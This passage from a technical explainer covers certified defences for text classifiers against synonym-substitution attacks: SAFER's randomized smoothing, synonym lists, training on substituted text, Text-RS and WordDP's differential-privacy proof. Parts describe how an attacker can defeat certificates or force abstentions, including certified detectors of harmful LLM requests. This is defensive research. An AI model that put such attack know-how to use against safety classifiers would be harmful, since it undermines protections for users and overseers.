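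Cohen and colleagues show how to turn a reported certified accuracy into a lower bound on the true one. If A is the reported share, m the number of texts and ρ the accepted chance of error, the true share for those texts is at least

[A − δ − sqrt(2δ(1 − δ) log(1/ρ) / m) − log(1/ρ) / (3m)] / (1 − δ).

For A = 0.8735, m = 1,250 and δ = ρ = 0.01, this gives 86.2%. The correction of about one percentage point is smaller than the uncertainty from testing only 1,250 reviews, which is roughly two points either way.

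Some uses require every certificate in a batch to be valid. A defender can get 99% confidence in all 1,250 together by setting δ to 0.01/1,250 for each text, which raises the sampling margin from 0.046 to 0.071. Repeating a failed test until it passes loses the 99% confidence, because each attempt adds another chance of error. Over ten attempts, the limit on the chance of at least one error rises from 1% to almost 10%. Drawing more copies after a failure requires a method designed for it, such as the confidence intervals for repeated checking in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems*.

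### Exact and sampled votes

Theorem 1 compares exact vote shares. Suppose a defender certifies a review in advance and an attacker then submits an altered version. The certificate guarantees that the original label still has the largest exact share on the altered version. However, the deployed system uses only a new random sample of votes, which may favour the wrong label if the attack has brought the exact shares close to a tie.

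In the worked example with three changes, a review needs an observed share above 0.803 to be certified. If its true share is also 0.803, the worst allowed attack lowers it by 0.28, to 0.523. A majority vote on the attacked review would give the wrong label about 29% of the time with 100 copies, 7% with 1,000 and 0.05% with 5,000. The vote is reliable with 5,000 copies because the certificate's sampling margin keeps the attacked share slightly above one half. A defender who certifies with 5,000 copies but labels incoming texts with only 100 to save time loses that protection.

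The system can also abstain when the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues' method returns a label only if a fair coin would be unlikely to produce the split between the top two labels. This limits the chance of returning a label other than the smoothed classifier's to a chosen α. On unaltered ImageNet images with α = 0.001, their classifier abstained on 12% with 100 copies per image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. With 100 copies, most abstentions were on images that the smoothed classifier would have mislabelled.

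An attacker can also try to make the classifier abstain. With α = 0.01, the attacked review above would get no answer about a quarter of the time with 5,000 copies, and about 99% of the time with 100. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying that the lead stays above some margin after an attack, not just above zero. The test in SAFER would then subtract a second sampling margin, for the later vote. If that vote also uses 5,000 copies, the required share in the example rises from 0.803 to 0.826, and a plain majority vote on any one attacked version has at most a 1% chance of giving a different label.

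### Certifying the text that arrives

A defender rarely has the original text of a review and can run the test only on the version received, which may already be altered. Certifying that version avoids the problem of a second sample because the test uses the received text's own votes, but the defender wants to know what label the original would have got.

SAFER's certificate for a received text can also cover the unseen original because Ye and colleagues assume that synonymy is symmetric. Let X be the original and Z the received text. Suppose the attacker changed at most R words, replacing each changed word x_i with a word z_i from its synonym set. By symmetry, x_i is also in the synonym set of z_i. Changing those same words back turns Z into X, so X is one of the texts that an attacker starting from Z could produce. A certificate for Z guarantees that the smoothed classifier gives all such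 texts the same label as Z, including X.

*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) uses the same reasoning for images on which an attacker may paste a patch. The received image differs from the original only in the area of the patch, so another patch of the same size could restore the original.

The argument fails if the list gives some synonyms in only one direction. Suppose "boring" is listed as a synonym of "dull", but "boring" has no listed synonyms. An attacker changes "dull plot" to "boring plot". As before, the perturbation sets of "dull" and "boring" share eight of their ten words, and those of "plot" and "story" are identical. When the defender tests "boring plot", both words have an overlap of 1, so q_Z = 0 and any true share above 0.5 is enough for a certificate. If "positive" has a share of 0.60, "boring plot" is certified. But "dull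 plot" could have a "positive" share of only 0.40, and the smoothed classifier would have labelled it negative.

Synonym lists can easily be asymmetric. If a list contains each word's eight nearest neighbours, like the one Alzantot and colleagues used, "boring" can be among the eight words nearest to "dull" while eight other words are nearer to "boring" than "dull" is. Ye and colleagues instead treat two words as synonyms if the cosine similarity of their vectors is at least 0.8, and this similarity is the same in both directions.

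The defender can fix this by adding the missing reverse entries or by calculating each received word's overlap over the words the attacker could have replaced with it. Zargarbashi and colleagues call the set of possible original texts the inverse ball. If the attacker inserts words, this set consists of the texts that deleting words from the received text can produce.

Symmetry makes any certificate issued for an attacked text valid, but an attacked text may not qualify for one. Published certified accuracies are measured on unaltered texts, and an attack can shrink the lead before the defender runs the test. With one change allowed in "terribly dull plot", q_X is 0.20, so certifying the original requires a true share above 0.70. If its true share is 0.85, it qualifies, but replacing "dull" with "boring" could lower the share to 0.65, which is enough to keep the label but too low for a certificate.

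The original's lead must cover the loss twice to guarantee that every attacked version also gets a certificate. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* provides this guarantee for images by testing clean ones against two patches at once. For the review with one change allowed, the required share rises from 0.70 to 0.90. With three changes allowed, the lead would have to exceed 4 × 0.28 = 1.12, which is impossible because a lead cannot exceed 1. An attacker who stays within the list may therefore be able to remove this review's certificate, even if the original vote was unanimous.

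## How does the guarantee depend on the synonym list?

The synonym list defines which attacks SAFER's certificate covers. Together with the perturbation sets, it also determines q_X, the most that those attacks can change a vote share. With an empty list, no attack would be possible, so nearly every text would qualify for a certificate. High certified accuracy is therefore impressive only if the list gives the attacker real choices.

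### How SAFER builds its lists

Ye and colleagues start from GloVe, a published collection of word vectors computed from how often words appear near one another. They first adjust the vectors with counter-fitting, which Alzantot and colleagues used to push antonyms apart. They then apply "all-but-the-top", which removes components that nearly all word vectors share and that make unrelated words look alike.

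SAFER counts two words as synonyms if the cosine similarity of their adjusted vectors is at least 0.8, which means the angle between the vectors is at most about 37 degrees. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020) instead accepts any word within a distance of 0.5 in a counter-fitted GloVe space. For vectors of length 1, this rule is stricter than SAFER's because it requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.875.

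Each word's perturbation set comes from a group containing every word that a chain of synonyms connects to it. If "dull" is a synonym of "boring" and "boring" is a synonym of "tedious", all three belong to one group, even if "dull" and "tedious" are not listed as synonyms. If the group has fewer than K words, the whole group is the perturbation set of each member. If it has K or more, each word's perturbation set consists of the K members most similar to it, including the word itself.

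Only groups of more than K words can weaken the certificate, because their members may have different sets of nearest words. A word and its synonyms always belong to the same group. If that group has at most K words, they have identical perturbation sets and an overlap of 1, so replacing one with another does not change the random copies or the vote shares.

The same rule ensures that synonyms have perturbation sets of equal size, as Theorem 1 assumes, because either both sets are the whole group or both contain K words from it.

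A single entry in the list can change the overlaps of many words. Suppose K is 100 and a group of 150 words consists of a cluster of 90 and a cluster of 60, joined by one pair of synonyms. Many of the 150 words may have overlaps below 1. If the defender deletes that pair, the group splits into two groups smaller than K, and every overlap becomes 1. The certificate then doesn't cover the deleted substitution, but none of the group's other substitutions weaken it.

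Chains can also end far from the starting word. Two words that share a synonym may have a cosine similarity as low as 0.28, and with one more link it can be negative. Large groups can therefore include words with unrelated or opposite meanings. In the list that Jia and colleagues used, chaining put "good" and "bad" in a group of 19,122 words. Of the other 30,878 words in that vocabulary, 24,389 had no neighbours. SAFER's groups must differ, since Jia and colleagues' list keeps up to eight near neighbours per word instead of applying the 0.8 threshold. Ye and colleagues do not report how large SAFER's groups are.

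### Choosing K

The defender can make more groups free by raising K, but the random copies then drift further from the original text. Ye and colleagues measured this trade-off on IMDB, using a convolutional network as the base classifier:

| K | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47 | 65.58 | 22.89 |
| 50 | 88.48 | 77.32 | 11.16 |
| 100 | 88.09 | 81.16 | 6.93 |
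| 250 | 84.83 | 79.98 | 4.85 |
| 1000 | 67.54 | 65.13 | 2.41 |

At K = 20, the smoothed classifier labels most reviews correctly but can't certify many of them, because small perturbation sets overlap less. Suppose the words in a large group lie evenly spaced along a line, and each perturbation set contains the K nearest words. Moving two places along the line then replaces two words in the set, so the overlap is 0.90 for K = 20 and 0.98 for K = 100. If an attacker could make ten such changes, the product of the overlaps would be 0.35 for K = 20, which is too low for any certificate, and 0.82 for K = 100. Real word vectors have hundreds of dimensions and are much less orderly, but exchanging a few words still reduces the overlap less in a larger set.

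At K = 1000, nearly every correctly classified review gets a certificate, but the classifier gets about a third of the reviews wrong, compared with half for random guessing. Most groups fit within K, and the smoothed classifier can't distinguish the members of such a group because they produce the same random copies. This is close to the scheme that Jia and colleagues rejected, in which all connected words share one representation. If "good" and "bad" are in the same group and K exceeds the group's size, replacing "good" with "bad" in a review doesn't change the vote.

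SAFER's default of K = 100 gave the highest certified accuracy. Its lead over K = 250 was 1.18 points, or about 15 of the 1,250 test reviews, which is too small to determine the best value precisely. Between K = 20 and K = 100, certified accuracy rose by almost 16 points while clean accuracy hardly changed.

### How many costly words a certified review can contain

Ye and colleagues let the attacker change every word, so every overlap below 1 counts against the certificate. With SAFER's sampling margin of 0.046 for two labels, even a unanimous vote passes the test only if

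1 − 2q_X − 0.046 > 0,

which means that q_X must be below 0.477 and the product of the overlaps above 0.523. If all costly words, meaning those with overlaps below 1, had an overlap of 0.95, a review could contain at most 12 of them. With overlaps of 0.99 it could contain 64. A split vote leaves less room:

| Observed share of the top label | Product of overlaps must exceed | Most words with overlap 0.95 | Most words with overlap 0.99 |
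|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.523 | 12 | 64 |
| 0.90 | 0.623 | 9 | 47 |
| 0.75 | 0.773 | 5 | 25 |

These limits restrict which reviews SAFER could certify. In a group of more than K words, every perturbation set has exactly K members, so an overlap is a whole number divided by K. The highest overlap below 1 is therefore 0.95 for K = 20 and 0.99 for K = 100. As a result, a review certified at K = 20 can contain at most 12 words with an overlap below 1, and one certified at K = 100 can contain at most 64, counting every repetition.

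At K = 20, Ye and colleagues certified 65.58% of the test reviews. In those reviews, which can be hundreds of words long, at most a dozen words had a synonym with a different perturbation set, even though the sets were this small. The actual number is probably lower, since few of these words will have the highest possible overlap with their synonyms' sets and few votes will be unanimous.

The list of Jia and colleagues gave the attacker more options. Under that list, the median IMDB review has 10^31 variants. Each word has at most eight substitutes, so a review with that many variants must contain at least 33 replaceable words. Three-quarters of the vocabulary words that have neighbours belong to the single giant group. If SAFER's list were equally dense, a typical review would contain far more than 12 words that weaken the guarantee, and certifying most reviews at K = 20 would be impossible.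 So SAFER's list must be considerably sparser, at least for words that are common in reviews.

A sparser list would also help explain why interval bound propagation did better in the SAFER experiments. Ye and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 79.74% for the method of Jia and colleagues, who had reported 74.2%. The two experiments also used different samples of test reviews, so the list may not account for the whole difference. But certified accuracies measured with different lists are not comparable, even when the attacker may change every word in both experiments.

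### When the attacker uses another list

A defender can certify against an attacker's synonym list without knowing it exactly, by using a longer list that contains it. This answers Zeng and colleagues' objection that a defender cannot know the attacker's list. For example, a defender worried about TextFooler could put all 50 of its candidates for each word into the synonym set, along with the reverse entries needed to make the list symmetric.

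Adding synonyms can lower a word's overlap, because the overlap depends on the word's least favourable synonym. In "terribly dull plot", the perturbation sets of "dull" and "boring" share eight of their ten words. If the defender adds "slow" to the synonyms of "dull", and the sets of "dull" and "slow" share only five words, the overlap of "dull" falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The review can then no longer get a certificate, even if the attacker may change only one word and the classifier labels all 1,000 copies negative.

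Longer lists also create more chains of synonyms, which merge groups that used to be separate. Some merged groups outgrow K, so substituting a word may begin to weaken the guarantee even if that word's own synonyms have not changed. The defender can raise K to compensate, but the IMDB experiment shows that this eventually lowers clean accuracy.

The objection by Zeng and colleagues is therefore decisive only if a defender needs protection from every possible substitution. A defender who wants protection from a known thesaurus, or from the tables in published attacks, can have it for as many texts as the overlaps allow. No list of moderate length can contain every substitution BERT-Attack might propose or every misspelling of a word.

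### Do listed substitutes keep the meaning?

A longer list also contains more words that are not really synonyms. If the list allows "good" to become "bad", a valid certificate for "a good film" guarantees that "a bad film" gets the same label, so one of the two labels must be wrong. The guarantee is useful only if human readers would also give the same label to every text it covers.

Cosine similarity is an imperfect guide to whether one word can validly replace another. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) points out that attacks accept a substitution when an automatic similarity score exceeds some threshold, and that only human judgements can show where the threshold should be. Ye and colleagues report no human judgements to support their threshold of 0.8. A stricter threshold might not be enough. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*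 (2022) found that the cosine similarity of word vectors does not easily detect some types of invalid substitution.

Human annotators have judged whether substitutions from similar lists preserve a sentence's sentiment. *Double Perturbation* (2021) searches near each test sentence for a variant on which a synonym substitution changes the classifier's answer. For 100 successful attacks, three annotators judged the sentiment before and after the substitution. Their judgement stayed the same for 85% of the original sentences and 71% of the variants. The variants also read slightly less naturally, scoring 3.63 out of 5 compared with 3.87 for the originals.

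Those results are less favourable than the 92.3% agreement that Alzantot and colleagues found for their altered reviews, but that figure compares judgements with the original label rather than with each other. Annotators also disagree about unaltered sentences, so some of the 15% may be noise. The substitutions in both studies came from attacks, which look for words that confuse a classifier, so an average entry in the list may preserve meaning better. Neither result shows what happens when an attacker changes every replaceable word at once, which SAFER's certificates allow.

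The wording of the question put to human judges matters too. For *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers judged 100 word pairs without context, and five workers judged each pair of text fragments in which an attack had swapped a word. Some workers accepted antonyms such as "good" and "bad" as matching. The researchers then added a note that the question was whether the meaning stayed the same, not whether both words fit the same context.

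For sentiment, a defender could have people check the synonyms listed for the words that matter most, such as "dull" and "excellent", and delete the bad ones. This would make the certificates more meaningful and might also split large groups, which would raise the overlaps of the remaining words. The checked list would still be specific to the task, because replacing "film" with "documentary" rarely changes whether a review is positive but could change a film genre classifier's answer.

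### Drawing from the whole vocabulary

The longest possible list allows any word to replace any other. If SAFER also used the whole vocabulary as every word's perturbation set, all overlaps would be 1 and no attack could change a vote share. But every copy would then be a string of random words, and all texts of the same length would get the same label. To keep some of the original text, the defender has to leave each word unchanged with some probability.

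Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) derive a certificate for this kind of noise in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. The noise keeps each token with probability 1 − β and otherwise replaces it with a token drawn uniformly from the rest of the vocabulary.

To see how much an attack can do, suppose that the attacker changes one token from a to b, and let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary. In copies of the original text, a appears at that position with probability 1 − β and every other token with probability β/(V − 1). In copies of the attacked text, b has the high probability and a has the low one. As long as 1 − β is larger than β/(V − 1), the smaller of the two probabilities is β/(V − 1) for every token in the vocabulary. Adding these up gives the probability that the two distributions share:

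shared probability = β × V/(V − 1).

For β = 0.25 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the overlap is 0.250005, almost equal to β. Chen and colleagues show that as the vocabulary grows, the guaranteed vote share after R changes approaches p − (1 − β^R), where p is the original share. This is SAFER's bound with an overlap of β for every changed word. It is also the exact bound for noise that hides tokens with probability β instead of replacing them.

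With two labels and a majority vote, the product β^R must therefore be above 1/2 in practice. Certifying a single arbitrary change requires replacing more than half of the tokens at random, and certifying five requires replacing more than 87%. The one exception, in theory, is when every possible copy gets the same label. The certificate then covers any number of changes, because each text has some chance of turning into any other text of its length. But no finite sample can prove that a vote is exactly unanimous.

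Chen and colleagues avoid this limit by replacing the majority vote with a much lower threshold. They test detectors for harmful requests to a language model, which flag a request whenever its share of "harmful" votes exceeds 0.000046. With β = 0.1, a nearly unanimous vote still guarantees a share of about 0.1 after one change, 0.01 after two and 0.0001 after four. A fifth change lowers the guaranteed share below the threshold.

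On 50 harmful requests, with a million copies drawn per request, the average number of certified token changes ranged from 1.02 for a detector based on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to 2.02 for one based on GPT-4o. In a smaller comparison, raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average to zero, as the formula predicts, because one change already leaves a guaranteed share of slightly less than 0.1.

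A harmful request may stop being harmful if an attacker replaces the action and its target. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens an attacker can always change without removing the harmful meaning, and got an average of 2.12. A detector certified against far more arbitrary substitutions than that would have to keep flagging requests that had become harmless, so a much stronger certificate would be undesirable for these short requests.

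Random replacement from the whole vocabulary also costs accuracy. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, measured this with an existing safety classifier on memes whose text and image are harmful only in combination. They kept only memes that the classifier flagged without noise, so its accuracy started at 100%. When they applied noise to the whole text and left the image alone, it fell as follows:

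| Share of tokens replaced (β) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100.00 |
| 0.10 | 75.71 |
| 0.25 | 32.38 |
| 0.50 | 3.81 |

The classifier missed almost every harmful meme at the replacement rate where a majority vote could begin to certify one change. Like Chen and colleagues, the team used a very low threshold for its certificates, which covered about one arbitrary token change on average. When the attacker could only add tokens at the end, the noise could leave the original text intact, and accuracy at β = 0.5 was 88.84%.

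Memes are a hard case because their harmful meaning often depends on one or two words. Zeng and colleagues hid words instead of replacing them and trained their classifiers on such texts. How much accuracy fell depended on the task. On AG News, it fell only from 96.2% with 40% of the words hidden to 91.1% with 90% hidden. On SST2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, it was 92.4% with 20% hidden and 81.4% with 80% hidden, but 49.6% with 90% hidden, no better than guessing. A news item about football usually contains many words that indicate its topic, whereas the sentiment of a sentence may depend entirely on the word "love".

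## How is the base classifier trained on substituted text?

SAFER's certificate is valid for any base classifier, but a classifier trained only on ordinary text will probably certify few inputs. Random copies contain word choices that hardly anyone would write, such as "frightfully leaden storyline" for "terribly dull plot". A classifier trained without such phrases mislabels more copies. With two labels, each mislabelled copy is a vote for the wrong label, so mislabelling one more copy in a hundred cuts the lead by two percentage points. In the worked example with q_X = 0.28, the classifier must mislabel fewer than 22% of the copies for the prediction to be certified.

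### SAFER's training loop

Ye and colleagues therefore train the base classifier on the kind of text it will vote on. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a small batch of labelled texts from the training set.
2. Replace every word with a random draw from its perturbation set, exactly as for the vote.
3. Keep the original labels.
4. Compute the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the altered batch, and adjust the network's weights slightly to lower it (a gradient step).

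Training draws new random synonyms each time a text comes up, so the network rarely sees the same version twice. Ye and colleagues trained for 10 epochs (complete passes through the training set) on IMDB and 20 on Amazon. They trained the networks that used interval bound propagation for 60 epochs on IMDB and 100 on Amazon.

IMDB has 25,000 training reviews, so ten epochs produce at most 250,000 altered ones. Certifying the 1,250 test reviews with 5,000 copies each took 6.25 million runs of the network. Training on a review takes more computation than classifying one, but certification still likely takes more in total.

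For BERT, the SAFER paper describes a lighter procedure, in which BERT turns each altered text into numerical features and training on altered text adjusts only the weights of the top layer. The paper does not specify whether Ye and colleagues had first tuned the rest of BERT on unaltered reviews. If the lower layers were never adapted to substituted text, much of the 87.35% certified accuracy is due to BERT's pre-training, which may already have made it robust to unusual synonyms.

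### What the loss controls

Classifiers usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy. For one copy, this loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and log is the natural logarithm. If the network mislabels the copy, some other label has a probability at least as high as p. The two cannot add up to more than 1, so p is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.693. Correctly labelled copies have a loss of at least zero. Averaging over all random copies of a text gives

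lost vote share ≤ average cross-entropy / log 2.

An average loss of 0.10 over the copies of a review thus guarantees that the correct label gets at least 85.6% of the vote. A low loss on the unaltered review doesn't ensure this, because the bound applies only to the copies in the average. Each step of SAFER's training loop estimates this average from one random copy per text, so training lowers an upper bound on the share of votes for wrong labels.

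The limit can be far above the actual number of lost votes. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 on every copy loses no votes, but its average loss of 0.67 puts the limit at 97% of votes. A single misclassified copy also adds as much loss when the correct label has probability 0.001 as ten misclassified copies do when it has probability 1/2.

The bound also gives a sufficient condition for a certificate. If the lost share is below 1/2 − q_X, the lead exceeds 2q_X, even if every lost vote goes to the same wrong label. Ignoring sampling error, a text therefore qualifies whenever

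average cross-entropy < (1/2 − q_X) × log 2.

For q_X = 0.28 the limit is 0.152, and for q_X = 0 it is 0.347.

Training cannot always bring the loss that low. When "good" and "bad" share a perturbation set, "a good film" and "a bad film" produce the same random copies. If the two appear equally often in training with opposite labels, the network's best option is to give each label a probability of 1/2, and its average loss cannot fall below log 2. Longer reviews contain other clues, but large perturbation sets remove many of those, which is probably why training on matching copies did not restore SAFER's clean accuracy at K = 1000.

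*Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) makes the general point that training with noise leaves fewer ways to fit the training data, which can reduce accuracy. But it also finds that a noise-trained model's accuracy on its training set is a better guide to its accuracy on new inputs after smoothing. A defender can therefore treat low accuracy on substituted training texts as a warning before computing any certificates.

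### An average is not a threshold

A certificate requires each text's vote share to pass that text's own threshold, whereas training lowers the average loss over all texts. The two aims can conflict. Take two reviews with q_X = 0.28, each of which needs a vote share above 0.78, and suppose for simplicity that every correctly labelled copy has a loss of 0.1 and every mislabelled copy a loss of 1.5:

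| Network | Vote shares of the correct label | Average loss | Reviews certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 and 0.76 | 0.436 | 0 |
| B | 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.450 | 1 |

Training prefers network A, which earns no certificates.

The conflict matters less if the average loss is low enough. Suppose every text had q_X = 0.28 and the average loss over all texts and copies were 0.05. A text can fail to qualify only if its own loss is at least 0.152. At most 33% of the texts could have a loss that high if the average is 0.05, so at least 67% would qualify. If the average were 0.152 or higher, this argument would not guarantee that any text qualifies.

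The thresholds also differ between texts, but SAFER's loop treats all texts alike. It keeps training on reviews that are already safe and on reviews whose q_X is too high for any vote to certify. Since q_X depends only on the word lists, a defender could calculate it for every training text in advance and give more weight to texts near their thresholds. That might raise certified accuracy, but it might also lower clean accuracy on the other texts.

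### Starting with easier text

Heavily altered text can be hard to learn from at first. WordDP, the method based on differential privacy that Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*, first trains its base classifier on unaltered text for "several epochs", until it performs reasonably well. The classifier is a small recurrent network that reads a text word by word. Training then continues on one randomly drawn neighbour of each training example, which is a version of the text with up to a fixed number of words replaced by synonyms.

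These neighbours are texts the attacker could write, whereas SAFER trains on copies drawn from the wider perturbation sets. Each method trains on the same type of text it uses for prediction. WordDP draws many neighbours per text for prediction, but Wang and colleagues find one per example enough for training.

Text-CRS, a certification framework that covers inserted, deleted and reordered words as well as synonyms, takes the gradual approach further. For insertions, it adds Gaussian noise to the word vectors, and training can fail when the noise is strong. With BERT on IMDB and a noise strength of 1.5, accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. Starting from a BERT model already trained with a noise strength of 0.1 raised accuracy to 84%.

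The Text-CRS training toolkit has two other parts. One centres the noise in each coordinate on that coordinate's average across the vocabulary, instead of on zero. The other puts a small network in front of the classifier to reconstruct the clean word vectors from the noisy ones. Together they raised the average clean accuracy of a recurrent network from 79.2% to 84.1%.

All these gains are for insertions. The Text-CRS classifiers for synonym substitution were trained without the toolkit, so its value for synonyms is untested. The gradual start would be the easiest part to adapt to synonyms. A defender could begin with small perturbation sets and enlarge them during training.

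### Continuous noise instead of word swaps

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack*, replace synonym swaps with noise. Because synonyms usually have nearby word vectors, their method, Text-RS, uses a small random shift of a word's vector in place of a substitution, and it can shift all the words of a text at once. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) similarly adds Gaussian noise to the outputs of a network's hidden layers on every run.

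Text-RS minimizes the sum of three terms:

- The usual classification loss.
- A consistency term, which measures how far the network's output moves when noise is added to the word vectors.
- A synonym term, which draws each word's vector towards those of its synonyms and pushes it away from randomly chosen other words.

The noise for each word starts with a standard deviation equal to the distance to the farthest of its five nearest synonyms. Because the noise applies to every coordinate, the whole shift is typically about 17 times as long as that distance in the 300-dimensional vectors that Zhang and colleagues used. They acknowledge that large noise makes training difficult, so they multiply each word's noise by a factor between 0 and 1 that is learned during training.

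Smaller factors make the network easier to train but the guarantee harder to earn. Let D be the distance from a word to its farthest listed synonym, and p_A and p_B the vote shares of the top label and the runner-up. To cover an attack on d words, the theorem requires the noise for each word to have a standard deviation of at least

2 × sqrt(d) × D / (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the same conversion from probabilities to standard deviations as in the image certificate. (The paper defines d as a fraction of the text's words, but the proof needs their number.) With two labels and the full noise, covering one changed word takes a vote share of 84.1%, four take 97.7% and nine take 99.87%. If training halves the noise, a single changed word already takes 97.7%. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy under attack but no certified accuracies, so they leave open how many reviews would meet these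 conditions.

Zhang and colleagues use continuous noise to save time, since certified training on discrete substitutions can involve listing the substitutes for every word and searching for the worst combination. This problem hardly applies to SAFER, which only looks up one random word per position. Zhang and colleagues trained their smaller networks for 20 epochs and report an average training time of 3.35 hours, but they give no times for competing methods. They also warn that generating the noise is too demanding for long texts.

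One disadvantage of Text-RS compared with SAFER is that the defender needs access to the network's word vectors. Text-RS did well against attacks on smaller networks. On IMDB, a convolutional network kept at least 80.6% accuracy under each of five attacks. BERT did much worse, with 38.3% accuracy under BERT-Attack, compared with 10.5% without a defence. BERT-Attack can use words that aren't listed as synonyms, and training a network to treat listed synonyms alike does not specifically protect it against those words.

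### How much does the training help?

Ye and colleagues write that standard training is possible and that training on altered text can improve the result, but they report no experiment with standard training. Wang and colleagues don't report one for WordDP either. No published experiment appears to isolate the effect for synonym swaps by certifying the same classifier trained with and without substituted text. This experiment would need only two convolutional networks, with the same perturbation sets and the same vote.

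The nearest evidence comes from the Text-RS paper, which adds the parts of the method one at a time to a convolutional network on IMDB:

| Version | Clean accuracy (%) | Lowest accuracy under five attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no noise | 88.8 | 4.4 |
| Ordinary training, noise at prediction only | 78.4 | 62.4 |
| Noise in training too, with the consistency term | 85.1 | 65.5 |
| Noise levels learned for each word | 85.6 | 74.7 |
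| Synonym term added (complete Text-RS) | 86.7 | 80.6 |

Adding noise only at prediction gave most of the resistance to these attacks but lowered clean accuracy by 10.4 points. Training with noise as well recovered 6.7 of those points and barely changed accuracy under attack. Zhang and colleagues ran each attack on only 500 texts, so a three-point difference in accuracy under attack could be chance.

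The recovered clean accuracy is encouraging for SAFER, because a certificate requires the correct label to win the vote by a wide margin. But the experiment used continuous noise and did not measure vote shares. It also introduced the consistency term and the training noise together, so the results don't separate their effects.

Jia and colleagues trained a network on altered text but did not use a vote, and its accuracy under attack was 35.2%. Training this way therefore seems to be a poor replacement for smoothing.

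Experiments on images vary the training noise more carefully. Cohen and colleagues fixed the voting noise at σ = 0.50 and trained base classifiers with other amounts. Certified accuracy was lower whenever the training noise differed from the voting noise, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much. If the same holds for text, training with too little substitution, such as K = 20 for a vote with K = 100, is worse than training with too much. *Center Smoothing* (2021), which certifies networks whose outputs are more complex than a label, found that guarantees were weaker without training noise but still useful.

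Pal and Sulam (2023) prove in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* that training with noise can't be expected to help without stronger assumptions about the data, and they describe the kinds of data for which it does help. Whether text altered by synonym swaps is one of those kinds remains to be tested.

Some recent defences against synonym attacks take other approaches. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and Bouri and colleagues use growth bounds, which limit how much a network's output can change when its input changes. *CluCERT* keeps the vote over altered copies but labels them with large language models, which a defender may be unable to train further.

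## How does WordDP get a guarantee from differential privacy, and does its proof hold?

SAFER bases its certificate on how many random copies two sentences share. WordDP instead uses a limit from differential privacy, but its published proof has a serious gap. When the attacker may change only some of a text's replaceable words, which is normal for long reviews, WordDP can certify the text even though swapping in one listed synonym changes its label. The guarantee does hold when the attacker may change every replaceable word and the synonyms form closed groups, and it then needs a weaker condition than Wang and colleagues require.

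### Differential privacy

A hospital may want to publish statistics from its patient records without letting anyone work out what a particular record contains. Differential privacy is a standard for doing this with randomness. A randomized algorithm M reads a database D and outputs a result. Two databases are neighbours if they differ in one record. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, an updated version of a 2006 conference paper, call M ε-differentially private if

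Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D') ∈ S]

for all neighbouring databases D and D' and every set S of possible results.

The privacy parameter ε sets how much the two distributions may differ. With ε = 0, they must be identical. With ε = 0.1, any result can be at most about 1.11 times as likely under one database as under its neighbour, and with ε = 1, at most about 2.72 times as likely. The limit applies in both directions because either database can take the role of D.

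Differential privacy limits the ratio of two probabilities, whereas SAFER's q_X limits their difference. Dwork and colleagues point out that the ratio is a much stricter measure. The difference between two distributions can be arbitrarily small while the ratio is infinite, because one distribution gives some result a probability of zero and the other does not. ε-differential privacy therefore fails, however large ε is, if even one result can be produced by only one of two neighbours.

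### The exponential mechanism

An algorithm that publishes a number can protect people's privacy by adding noise to it, but noise makes less sense when the algorithm has to choose one option from a list. The standard tool for private choices is the exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*.

Ted's privacy blog post *Choosing things privately with the exponential mechanism* uses the example of a poll on the year's best science-fiction book. *Network Effect* has 50 votes, *Hench* and *The Hidden Girl* have 49 each, *The Relentless Moon* has 47, and two others have 46. Announcing the winner would break differential privacy because one more vote for *The Hidden Girl* would create a tie, and if a coin flip settled it, that book's chance of winning would rise from zero to one half.

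The exponential mechanism gives every book some chance of winning. With ε = log 2, e^ε is 2, so Ted halves a book's weight for each vote it is behind the leader. The six books have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. If these were the only books, the weights would sum to 2.25, and *The Hidden Girl* would win with probability 0.5/2.25, or 22%. An extra vote would double its weight to 1 but also raise the sum to 2.75, so its chance would rise to 36%, which is less than double.

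In general, each option r has a utility score u(D, r), which measures how good that option is for the database D. The mechanism picks r with a probability proportional to

exp(ε × u(D, r) / (2Δ)),

where Δ, the sensitivity, is the most that any option's utility can change between neighbouring databases. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights, called the normalising factor, turns the weights into probabilities.

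The formula has a 2 because the normalising factor changes too. Smith (2023) gives the proof in two steps in the lecture notes *Selection Problems, the Exponential Mechanism, and Report Noisy Max*. Moving to a neighbouring database changes each option's weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The normalising factor is a sum of such weights, so it also changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). An option's probability is its weight divided by the normalising factor, so it changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2) × e^(ε/2) = e^ε. The poll doesn't need the 2, because an extra voter can only raise scores. Both steps assume that the two databases have the same list of options.

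### From private databases to robust images

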